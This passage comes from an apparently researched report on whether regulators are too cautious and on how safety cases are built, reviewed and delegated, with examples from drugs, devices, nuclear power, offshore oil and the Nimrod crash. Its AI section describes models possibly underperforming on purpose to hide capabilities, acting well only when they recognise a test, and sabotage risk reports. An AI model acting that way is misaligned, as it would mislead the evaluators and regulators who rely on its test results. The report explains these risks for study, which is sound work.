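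Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be dangerous. A drug with clear evidence may pass quickly and safely, while one with troubling data may keep reviewers arguing until the deadline. Approvals made just before the deadline might then turn out worse because the cases were harder, not because reviewers rushed. None of these studies can fully separate the two explanations. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that Carpenter recommended steadier growth in the FDA's resources and less reliance on deadlines, which would make sense under either explanation.

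### Safety problems after approval

Downing and colleagues found at least one safety event for 71 of the 222 products, or 32 per cent. Of the 123 events, 61 were new boxed warnings (the most serious kind that a drug label carries), 59 were safety communications and only 3 were withdrawals. These figures do not necessarily show that approval was lax. A warning added after approval often means that a rare side effect, which no trial of ordinary size would have found, appeared once many thousands of people were taking the drug. Most such drugs remain worth having with the warning attached.

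The rate was higher for products that received accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence when a disease is serious. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them, typically about two years after approval, though only two left the market for safety reasons. Earlier access may be worth the added risk when a cancer is fatal. Neither study counts the good drugs that the FDA refused or that companies never submitted, so neither can show that the agency's overall standard was right.

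### What the FDA has asked for since 2025

In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, a senior official at the agency, announced that one well-run trial with confirmatory evidence would by default be enough to approve a new drug. The agency had customarily asked for two trials. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the law had not required two since 1997, and BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs had already reached the market on one.

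The effect of dropping a trial is easy to calculate if we ignore the confirmatory evidence. Suppose each trial passes 2.5 per cent of useless drugs and 90 per cent of drugs that work, and that two trials give independent results.

| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs that pass | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Working drugs that fail | 10% | 19% |
| Share of approved drugs that are useless, if half of candidates work | 2.7% | 0.08% |
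| Share of approved drugs that are useless, if one in five works | 10% | 0.3% |

A second trial screens out nearly all the ineffective drugs but nearly doubles the number of effective ones that fail. Where only one candidate in five works, a drug that passes a single trial still has a 90 per cent chance of being effective, well above even the 58 per cent that Montazerhodjat and Lo's severity scores imply for prostate cancer. On that reasoning, the two-trial custom was too strict for many diseases. But the table covers only whether drugs work, and a second trial also doubles the number of patients in whom a side effect might appear.

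Makary and Prasad predicted that the FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs would bring a surge in drug development. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that they cited no evidence for this. BioCentury also doubted the prediction in *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), because the policy largely described what the agency was already doing. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials were more worried about how the two men had developed and announced the policy. Five days after the announcement, the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for individualized treatments for rare diseases, which Arnold & Porter describes in *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

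Within about nine months, the same FDA leadership raised its evidence requirements for vaccines and lowered them for most other products. In May 2025 Makary and Prasad said that new COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65 would need fresh randomized trials. In the same week as the one-trial announcement, the FDA reversed course and agreed to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

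### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Drug studies mostly compare one regulator with itself at different times, but with medical devices researchers can compare two systems operating at once. In Europe a notified body certifies a device, while in the United States the FDA decides whether it can be sold. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, bone and joint, and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

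Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27 per cent) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjustment for device type, company size and several other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2.

Europeans got medical devices earlier than Americans, by a margin that depended on the American procedure. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports a median gap of one month for devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an existing product, and 36.3 months for those that needed its full premarket approval. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found gaps of three to seven years for ten heart and circulatory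 treatments. Its sample came from technologies that Austrian hospitals wanted to pay for soon after European approval, so it leans towards the newest devices.

Less demanding review before approval is the obvious explanation for the extra alerts, but the two groups differ in other ways. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 had no American approval. The FDA may have refused some of them, and the makers of others may never have applied. Alerts also depend on how diligently companies report. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, cites a rise in manufacturers' safety notices in Britain from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, which more dangerous devices alone can't explain. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, which deals with part of this problem.

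The comparison's larger gap is that it includes the harm from early approval but not the benefit. If catching a third of the faulty devices had meant making everyone wait three years for the good ones, patients could have gained or lost overall, depending on how much the good ones helped them. Hwang drew a moderate conclusion, telling TCTMD that the FDA could move faster on devices with rigorous early evidence of a large benefit.

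Early approval also led to less early use than the dates suggest. Hwang pointed to work by Matthew Grennan and colleagues indicating that European doctors hardly used new devices until results arrived from trials, which companies were often running to satisfy the FDA. American demands for evidence thus partly protected European patients, who might have done worse if the United States had adopted the European system. All of these devices predate the stricter EU law that took effect in 2021.

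### Nuclear licensing

Researchers can't run experiments on reactor accidents, and serious accidents are too rare to compare their rates under strict and lenient regulators. The debate over whether nuclear regulators have been too cautious is therefore mostly about the time and money regulation takes and the effects of very low doses of radiation.

In the United States, a reactor developer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which charges by the hour for its reviews. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application for its first design. Some of that money paid for engineering that any design would have needed. The NRC approved the design in August 2020, after a review of about three and a half years. Despite this approval, NuScale and its first customer cancelled their project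 in 2023 after the expected price of power rose sharply.

In 2008, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build two reactors, and they received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original cost estimate of about $14 billion. Licensing took four of the roughly sixteen years, so a quicker licence probably would not have kept the project within budget. Regulation played a larger part than those four years suggest, however, because inspections and approved design changes continue throughout construction.

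The dispute over how strict radiation limits should be concerns the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to radiation dose, down to zero. A 2006 review by the US National Academies, known as BEIR VII, supported the model. It estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts, about 30 years of natural background radiation in the United States, would give cancer to about one person in 100, in addition to the 42 who would get it anyway.

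Effects at lower doses are very hard to detect. A study would need about 38,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of seeing one extra case per 100 people against that background. At a tenth of the dose, the model predicts one extra case per 1,000, and the study would need about 3.8 million people in each group. Opponents of the model argue that regulators are spending money to prevent harm that nobody has shown to exist. Its supporters reply that studies would be expected to miss a small effect even if it were real. In a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, with no sign of a weaker relationship at low doses. The uncertainty was considerable, and smoking and other differences between workers are hard to rule out. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions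 to abandon the model.

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so. He told the NRC to reconsider the linear model of radiation risk and the related rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. He also required it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and gave it nine months to propose new rules and until November 2026 to make them final. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, said the order would weaken independent oversight.

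The 18-month limit governs how quickly the NRC reviews applications, while the radiation provisions would relax the standard that reactors must meet. The NRC showed that it could work that fast under its existing radiation rules when it finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. How much money the radiation provisions would save is uncertain, because many of a reactor's most expensive safety systems exist to prevent a large release, and nobody disputes that large doses are harmful.

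In Britain, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It described a slow and fragmented system in which both regulators and developers were more risk-averse than the danger justified, and made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead regulation. British law requires operators to reduce risk only until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, so part of the complaint was that people were applying the standard more strictly than the law demands.

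The taskforce's most quoted example was the £700 million of measures to protect fish at the Hinkley Point C power station. Conservation groups including the Wildlife Trusts disputed how it had weighed that cost against the damage to wildlife, and warned that its proposals would weaken the protection of habitats. Either way, the example concerns environmental permits, so it is little evidence about nuclear safety. Critics of "nuclear regulation" often count the costs of environmental permits and reactor safety together.

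### Drones

In 2018 a committee of the National Academies examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was regulating drones. It concluded that fear of making a mistake had made the agency's culture too often overly conservative. The FAA had been applying habits from passenger aircraft, where a failure can kill hundreds of people on board, to drones, which carry nobody. It often asked what might go wrong with a proposed flight without asking what the flight would replace. For example, a drone that inspects a radio mast spares a worker the climb.

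The committee recommended that the FAA estimate the probability and severity of accidents numerically and accept risks similar to those the public already tolerates elsewhere. Its finding is an expert judgement about how officials reasoned, and it included no count of accidents prevented or benefits lost. The criticism is still more specific than most because it identifies a standard meant for a different product. Critics have also accused the FAA of too little caution over the Boeing 737 MAX.

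### A high bar and a slow review

Caution thus varies within a single agency, and the evidence that it is excessive is stronger for some products and stages than for others. The charge of excessive caution also combines two complaints. One is that the standard is too high, so the regulator refuses products that would do more good than harm or demands more proof than the decision warrants. The other is that review is too slow, so the maker is still waiting for an answer when the evidence already meets the standard.

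The user-fee studies are good evidence of slow review, while Peltzman's study is evidence of a high standard for approval. Many of the drugs he counted as missing never reached an FDA reviewer because companies had abandoned them or never started developing them, so extra reviewers would not have got them approved. The 36-month gap for high-risk devices reflects both slow review and a high standard, but we can't tell from Hwang and colleagues' data how much each contributed.

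For drugs, the amount of evidence regulators require probably matters more than how fast they review it. The Cato Institute article says it takes 12 to 15 years to bring a drug to market. A review of 14.2 months is 8 to 10 per cent of that, so halving it would bring the drug to patients about seven months sooner. Regulators are responsible for only part of the remaining time, because development also takes years for scientific reasons, but requiring fewer or smaller trials could easily save more time than the fastest possible review.

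Outside auditors can speed up slow reviews by reading test results, checking calculations and inspecting factories while the regulator's own staff work on something else. In principle, they can do this without changing what counts as safe enough. An auditor who applies an excessive standard will still fail the product or require another trial. If auditors pass products that the regulator would have refused on the same evidence, they have lowered the standard without anyone having decided to. The regulator or the legislature should make any decision to lower it, and do so openly, as with the FDA's one-trial policy.

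Deadlines also affect the pace of reviews, but they don't add capacity. The 1992 law paired them with money for more reviewers. The 2025 order sets a firm deadline for the NRC and requires it to cut staff, though the teams that license new reactors are allowed to grow. If those teams don't grow, the commission will have to save time elsewhere in the review to meet the deadline.

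## How a safety case is built, reviewed and got wrong

A regulator can save its own staff some work by making the company explain, in a safety case, why its product is safe. The regulator then looks for weaknesses in the argument. If the argument doesn't convince the regulator, the company can't operate, even if it has broken no particular rule.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, dates the first formal use of the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The British government extended it to offshore oil after that industry's deadliest accident.

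### From fixed rules to the operator's argument

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The judge Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management. More men in the accommodation block might have lived if someone had told them to escape by any means they could. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, added that life rafts had failed to inflate, that the automatic fire pumps were on manual control, and that pipelines had kept feeding gas to the fire.

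The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of the faults it found. One prosecution followed an earlier accident in which the permit-to-work system, which controls who may work on which equipment, had broken down. Dobson said the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. More inspectors might have found more faults, but Cullen mainly criticised the department for paying too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. The company's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well, and nobody had required them to justify that belief.

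Cullen recommended that every operator assess the major hazards on its own installation and submit the result as a safety case. The government agreed and put the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, in charge of reviewing the cases. The new regulations took effect in May 1993. After November 1995 it would be illegal to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

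Fixed rules are easy to follow and check. If a rule requires a fire pump of a certain capacity, the company knows what to buy, an inspector can check it in minutes, and a second inspector will probably agree with the first. But a rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A British committee also found in the 1970s that companies complied without thinking, and that rules took so long to make that many were out of date when they came into force (Graydon and Holloway, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016).

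To write a safety case, the operator has to think about its own installation, including hazards no other installation has. But reviewing it takes more skill, and two competent reviewers can disagree. Cullen wanted most offshore regulations to set goals, but expected some detailed rules would still be necessary.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The offshore regulations require the operator to reduce the risk of a major accident to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than to a single acceptable level. Like a British nuclear operator, it may stop only where the money, time and trouble needed to go further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes this test from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

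Suppose 100 people work on a platform and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying in a major accident. Over the platform's remaining 20 years, we would expect two deaths. A new fire wall would halve the risk and so save one life on average. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, a wall that cost £3 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably still have to build it, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit, but could refuse if the wall cost £100 million.

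HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to subtract the operator's own savings from the cost. If the wall would also prevent £1 million of damage to equipment, the cost to compare with the £2 million benefit falls to £2 million. The test is designed to favour safety over money, much as a regulator makes approval harder by giving harm extra weight. But the operator and HSE can still disagree about what counts as gross disproportion, and about the risk estimates on which the calculation depends.

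### Building a small case

Suppose an operator wants to show that 40 workers on a gas platform would survive a fire in the compressor. The platform has a refuge, a protected room where people can wait before they board the lifeboats.

The top claim is that everyone on board can survive a compressor fire and leave the platform. This is a claim about an outcome, so showing that the refuge meets a design standard would not be enough to support it. The context states the conditions under which the claim holds, such as 40 people on board and waves below a certain height. If the operator later brings in 20 more workers, it needs to revise the case.

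The operator then divides the top claim into three sub-claims:

- Everyone can reach the refuge within 10 minutes of the alarm.
- The refuge stays habitable for 60 minutes.
- The crew can load and launch the lifeboats within 30 minutes.

Those figures leave a margin of 20 minutes. The evidence consists of timed drills, furnace tests on the refuge's walls and practice launches of the lifeboats. The operator must also list its assumptions, such as that the fire pumps start automatically and that valves cut off the gas in the pipelines.

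The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false. Some contradict a claim directly, such as a drill that took 14 minutes. Others weaken the evidence, for example if every drill took place in daylight without smoke. A defeater can also show that the reasoning is incomplete. All three sub-claims about the refuge could be true and people could still die there because nobody ordered them to leave, as happened on Piper Alpha. The operator might respond by naming a person who must give the order and a deputy in case that person is dead or cut off.

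| Part of the case | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Does it describe the outcome that matters, and what would prove it wrong? |
| Context | Is this how the platform operates now, or how its designers expected it to operate? |
| Sub-claims | Could all of them be true and the top claim still be false? |
| Evidence | Did the tests use the real equipment, in conditions like those of a fire? |
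| Assumptions | Who checks that the pumps are on automatic, and how often? |
| Defeaters | Who looked for them, and which ones has the operator not answered? |

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence below. This makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether the evidence, such as a furnace test, is sound. A second, independent line of evidence would strengthen the case more than a neater diagram.

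Offshore, the operator writes the case, and HSE reviews it and decides whether to accept it. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before acceptance and 575 about problems that might prevent it. In a limited sample, about 10 per cent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, such as engineering changes. Another 45 per cent led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent to supply more information. One platform got six new mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its case after HSE questioned whether the risks to workers were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

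HSE argues that operators also fix problems before they submit a case, because they know that someone will examine it closely. The 10 per cent rate, which may look poor for so much correspondence, would not include those fixes. HSE's argument is plausible, but counting notes cannot show how often this happens.

### Arguing that an AI model isn't capable enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should write safety cases too. An internal or external reviewer would examine the case, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. The system would count as unsafe until the argument showed otherwise. A case would have four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds.

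Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They count the risk as unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing can't directly show that the probability is lower than that. If no such event happens in *n* years of use, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*, so ruling out a probability above 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million years without an event. The claim that the risk is acceptable therefore depends almost entirely on the argument in the safety case, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like their sketch would be good enough.

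The argument they chose was that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute worked out this kind of argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It has four main steps:

1. Describe how the model might cause serious harm, for instance by helping an unskilled criminal break into a company's network.
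2. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network.
3. Decide the conditions of the test, including which tools the model gets and how many attempts.
4. Run the tests and compare the results with the claim that the model lacks the ability.

Each step has its own defeaters, or reasons it might be wrong. The researchers may have overlooked a method of attack, or the practice network may be harder to break into than a real one. A skilled user might get more out of the model than the testers did. The model might also fail on purpose to hide what it can do.

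This argument suited the models of 2024, but it lapses once a model can do the proxy tasks. Passing them removes the evidence that the model couldn't cause a disaster, though it doesn't prove that the model will cause one. The argument can also lapse without any change to the model, because users keep finding better tools and instructions for it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer therefore allows in advance for a year of such improvements and for additional training that uses 10 per cent as much computing power as the original training. If progress exceeds those margins, the developer has to write a new case.

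The leading models of 2026 are too good at hacking for their developers to argue that they are safe because they can't do serious harm. A developer can argue instead that safeguards stop people from misusing the model, or that the model itself won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both claims are harder to support. If a model repeatedly fails a well-run test, it probably can't do the task, but good behavior in a test is weaker evidence because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

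### Developers' risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published something close to a safety case for two models it had already released, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that these models might act on aims Anthropic never intended and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

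Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but doubted parts of Anthropic's argument and evidence. METR's reviewers had seen the full text, including passages the company removed from the public version.

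For many claims in this review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's reasoning followed from what the company told its reviewers, but weaker evidence that the company told them everything that mattered.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It received five passages that the public could not see and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also had evidence of its own, including measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. It reviewed the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revised one that it received on 3 March, and it published both reviews with a list of the differences between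 them.

METR followed the same procedure in May 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, none of which had the right to approve what METR published. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR still said this pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

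HSE can stop an operator from opening an offshore platform. METR can criticize a developer's argument in public, but it can't stop the developer from releasing a model. The pilot review also came after the models were in use, so it could not have served as certification before release.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

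The Nimrod already had a safety case. Between 2001 and 2005 its manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including H73, which was both. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the task properly and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read the company's reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "tolerable".

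QinetiQ should have caught these mistakes, but it never clarified its role. It sent someone poorly briefed to the most important handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, so the ministry could point to approval from an adviser that had not examined the argument.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling only in about 1989 and the air force had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004 the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted everyone.

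Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Hazard H73 was already on the list, and the people responsible needed only to assess it properly, so this conclusion is less open to the overconfidence in hindsight that is common in inquiries.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, criticised military safety cases in general. He said that consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it in obscure language, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and rarely consulted the people who flew and repaired it. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that it had a safety case.

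He said auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that audits had "tended to chase paper trails". An auditor can confirm that a company holds a safety case, follows it and updates it on time without asking whether it is adequate.

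Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. He recommended that it rename them "Risk Cases", write them itself, keep them short and give front-line staff a major part in them. Writing them in-house would help people who know the aircraft to spot its hazards, but could also leave an organization judging its own argument. He also proposed an independent airworthiness authority. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement of December 2009.

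### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away anything else. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats this confirmation bias as one of her main objections. Engineers asked how a system could kill someone search differently from engineers asked to show that it won't.

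The Nimrod fits this account, since its safety case began from the belief that the aircraft was safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, went further and said that writing a case free of the bias was extremely difficult or even impossible. However, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that its author had seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. Some companies submitted the same material for the same equipment in civil aviation, where the procedure is different. This is one practitioner's experience, but it supports the point that a company that has to pass a fixed test also wants to pass, and may choose its evidence accordingly.

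We can use the two errors from certification to see how much this bias matters. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that a determined author can write a convincing case for 90 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the probability that a system is safe only from 50 to 60 per cent. If reviewers search for defeaters, perhaps only 80 per cent of the safe systems and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones still have a convincing case. A convincing case then raises the probability to 89 per cent, but twice as many safe systems are refused.

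Several methods require a safety case's author to look for reasons it could be wrong. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the author must list reasons to doubt every claim, every item of evidence and every step of reasoning. These reasons are called defeaters, and confidence grows only as evidence removes them. A team that has dealt with eight out of ten defeaters reports that number, along with the two that remain. This doesn't mean that the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, because one of the remaining two could invalidate the safety claim.

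The method answers part of Leveson's objection, since the author can no longer complete a safety case just by collecting favourable evidence. But an author who believes the system is safe may list only weak doubts and then dismiss them, so someone with no stake in the answer needs to add to the list. Even a complete list would not have saved the Nimrod if nobody had read it. H73 was in effect a defeater that had been written down and left unanswered.

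### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who has read a long argument still has to decide whether it is strong enough. Some researchers have proposed that the reviewer score each piece of evidence and use a formula to combine the scores into a level of confidence in the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, examined 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related claims. Six used methods that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' worked examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. For two of the others they had no worked example to start from, and for the third they had no suitable basis for a test.

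One common fault was that good evidence in one place could hide missing or unfavourable evidence in another. Suppose an aircraft has 21 hazards, and the evidence fully covers 20 of them but doesn't cover the last at all. A simple average gives 95 per cent confidence that the designers have dealt with every hazard, when we know they have not.

Some results also depended on how the analyst had defined the hazards. For example, a formula might multiply together the analyst's confidence that each hazard is under control. An analyst who treats fire as one hazard, with 99 per cent confidence, gets a result of 99 per cent, but one who divides it into ten kinds of fire, each with 99 per cent confidence, gets about 90 per cent for the same aircraft.

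The inventors offered little evidence that their techniques worked. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points. The formula differed from the students' answers by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points. This is encouraging, but the inventors had used the same students to set the formula's parameters. For another technique, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a questionnaire. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none had measured whether it did.

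Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend these techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until someone has validated them further. They didn't show that unaided judgement does better, and the students' answers suggest that it is fairly inconsistent too. A reviewer could still use a formula to find the parts of an argument that most affect the result, but officials may trust a precise figure more than the scores behind it justify.

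### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

In its evaluation of the offshore regime, HSE compared the risk of death on 13 installations before and after the improvements that operators planned in their safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction.

These figures are predictions by the operators and their contractors, not recorded deaths. The starting figure also seems high. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if the rest of the industry had been equally dangerous, about 50 people would have died each year. That would match the death toll of Piper Alpha every three or four years, far worse than the industry's actual record. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the calculations overstated the risk. HSE argued that such errors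 would partly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, which is reasonable if they affected both figures equally.

The safety cases may not have caused the improvement either. Operators had been changing their platforms since 1988 because of the disaster, other new regulations and commercial pressures. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten named Cullen's report as the main influence. The regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

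Of 1,102 workers who filled in a questionnaire, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But nearly a quarter thought that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, so some of the workers who felt more confident misunderstood what a safety case was.

More recent research has done little to settle how useful safety cases are. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at the University of York, call the evidence for their value poor. The main review of their effectiveness relied on interviews and on earlier publications, few of which had tested anything systematically. Much of the early research on safety cases took place at York, so the criticism comes from people with good reason to defend the method.

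Habli and colleagues also explain why better evidence is hard to get. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company is likely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. The money spent on a safety case might also have done more good if spent on following detailed rules. They therefore suggest that researchers start by watching engineers at work to find out whether writing the argument makes them notice hazards they would otherwise have missed.

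## How regulators hand assessment work to outside bodies

A safety case is useful only if someone competent reads it, and many regulators have too few staff qualified to do so. They can delegate part of the assessment to an outside body, as regulators in medicine, aviation and shipping have done for decades. Some delegate only the first reading of the file, while others also delegate the decision. The table compares four systems, with one typical product for each.

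| | Hip implant, EU | Thermometer, US | Airliner design, US | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | EU lawmakers and standards bodies | FDA and the standards bodies it recognizes | FAA | Governments by treaty, and the classification society |
| Who examines? | Notified body | Accredited reviewer | Approved unit inside the manufacturer | Classification society |
| Who decides? | Notified body | FDA | FAA | The society, in the flag state's name |
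| Who can reopen the decision? | National authorities | FDA | FAA | Flag state; a port can detain the ship |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Maker, and sometimes the notified body | Maker | Manufacturer | Owner, with the flag state answerable to other governments |

### A hip implant in the European Union

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in 2021, lists general requirements for safety and performance. European standards bodies detail many of these requirements in technical standards, and a device that meets a recognized standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements that standard covers. Most EU product laws use assessment procedures from a common set lettered A to H, but the medical device rules set out their own in annexes, as Jacobs and colleagues point out.

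Makers of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, declare their own compliance. A hip implant is in the highest risk class, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body. The maker may apply to only one notified body at a time and must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

Before the notified body could assess any devices, officials from its home country visited its offices with experts from the European Commission and other member states to check its staff, procedures and independence. The country then designated it for particular kinds of device, so a body competent to assess wound dressings can't automatically assess pacemakers.

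The notified body reads the implant's technical file, which includes the design, the wear tests and the clinical evidence. It also visits the factory to see whether the company can keep producing what the file describes. If the implant is new, the notified body sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to an expert panel appointed by the Commission. The panel may give an opinion, particularly if the design is novel and could seriously affect patients. The notified body can disagree with the panel but must give its reasons. It then decides whether to grant the certificate, which no public official has to sign.

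A certificate lasts up to five years, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to drop that limit. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year and must also visit unannounced at least once every five years. The national authority visits the notified body and reviews a sample of its file assessments. If the work is poor, the authority can restrict or withdraw the designation and make the notified body cancel certificates it should not have issued. National authorities can also order a dangerous implant off the market even if its certificate is still valid.

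An injured patient would normally sue the manufacturer. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, but national law largely determines whether a patient can claim against them, as patients with PIP breast implants discovered.

### A thermometer in the United States

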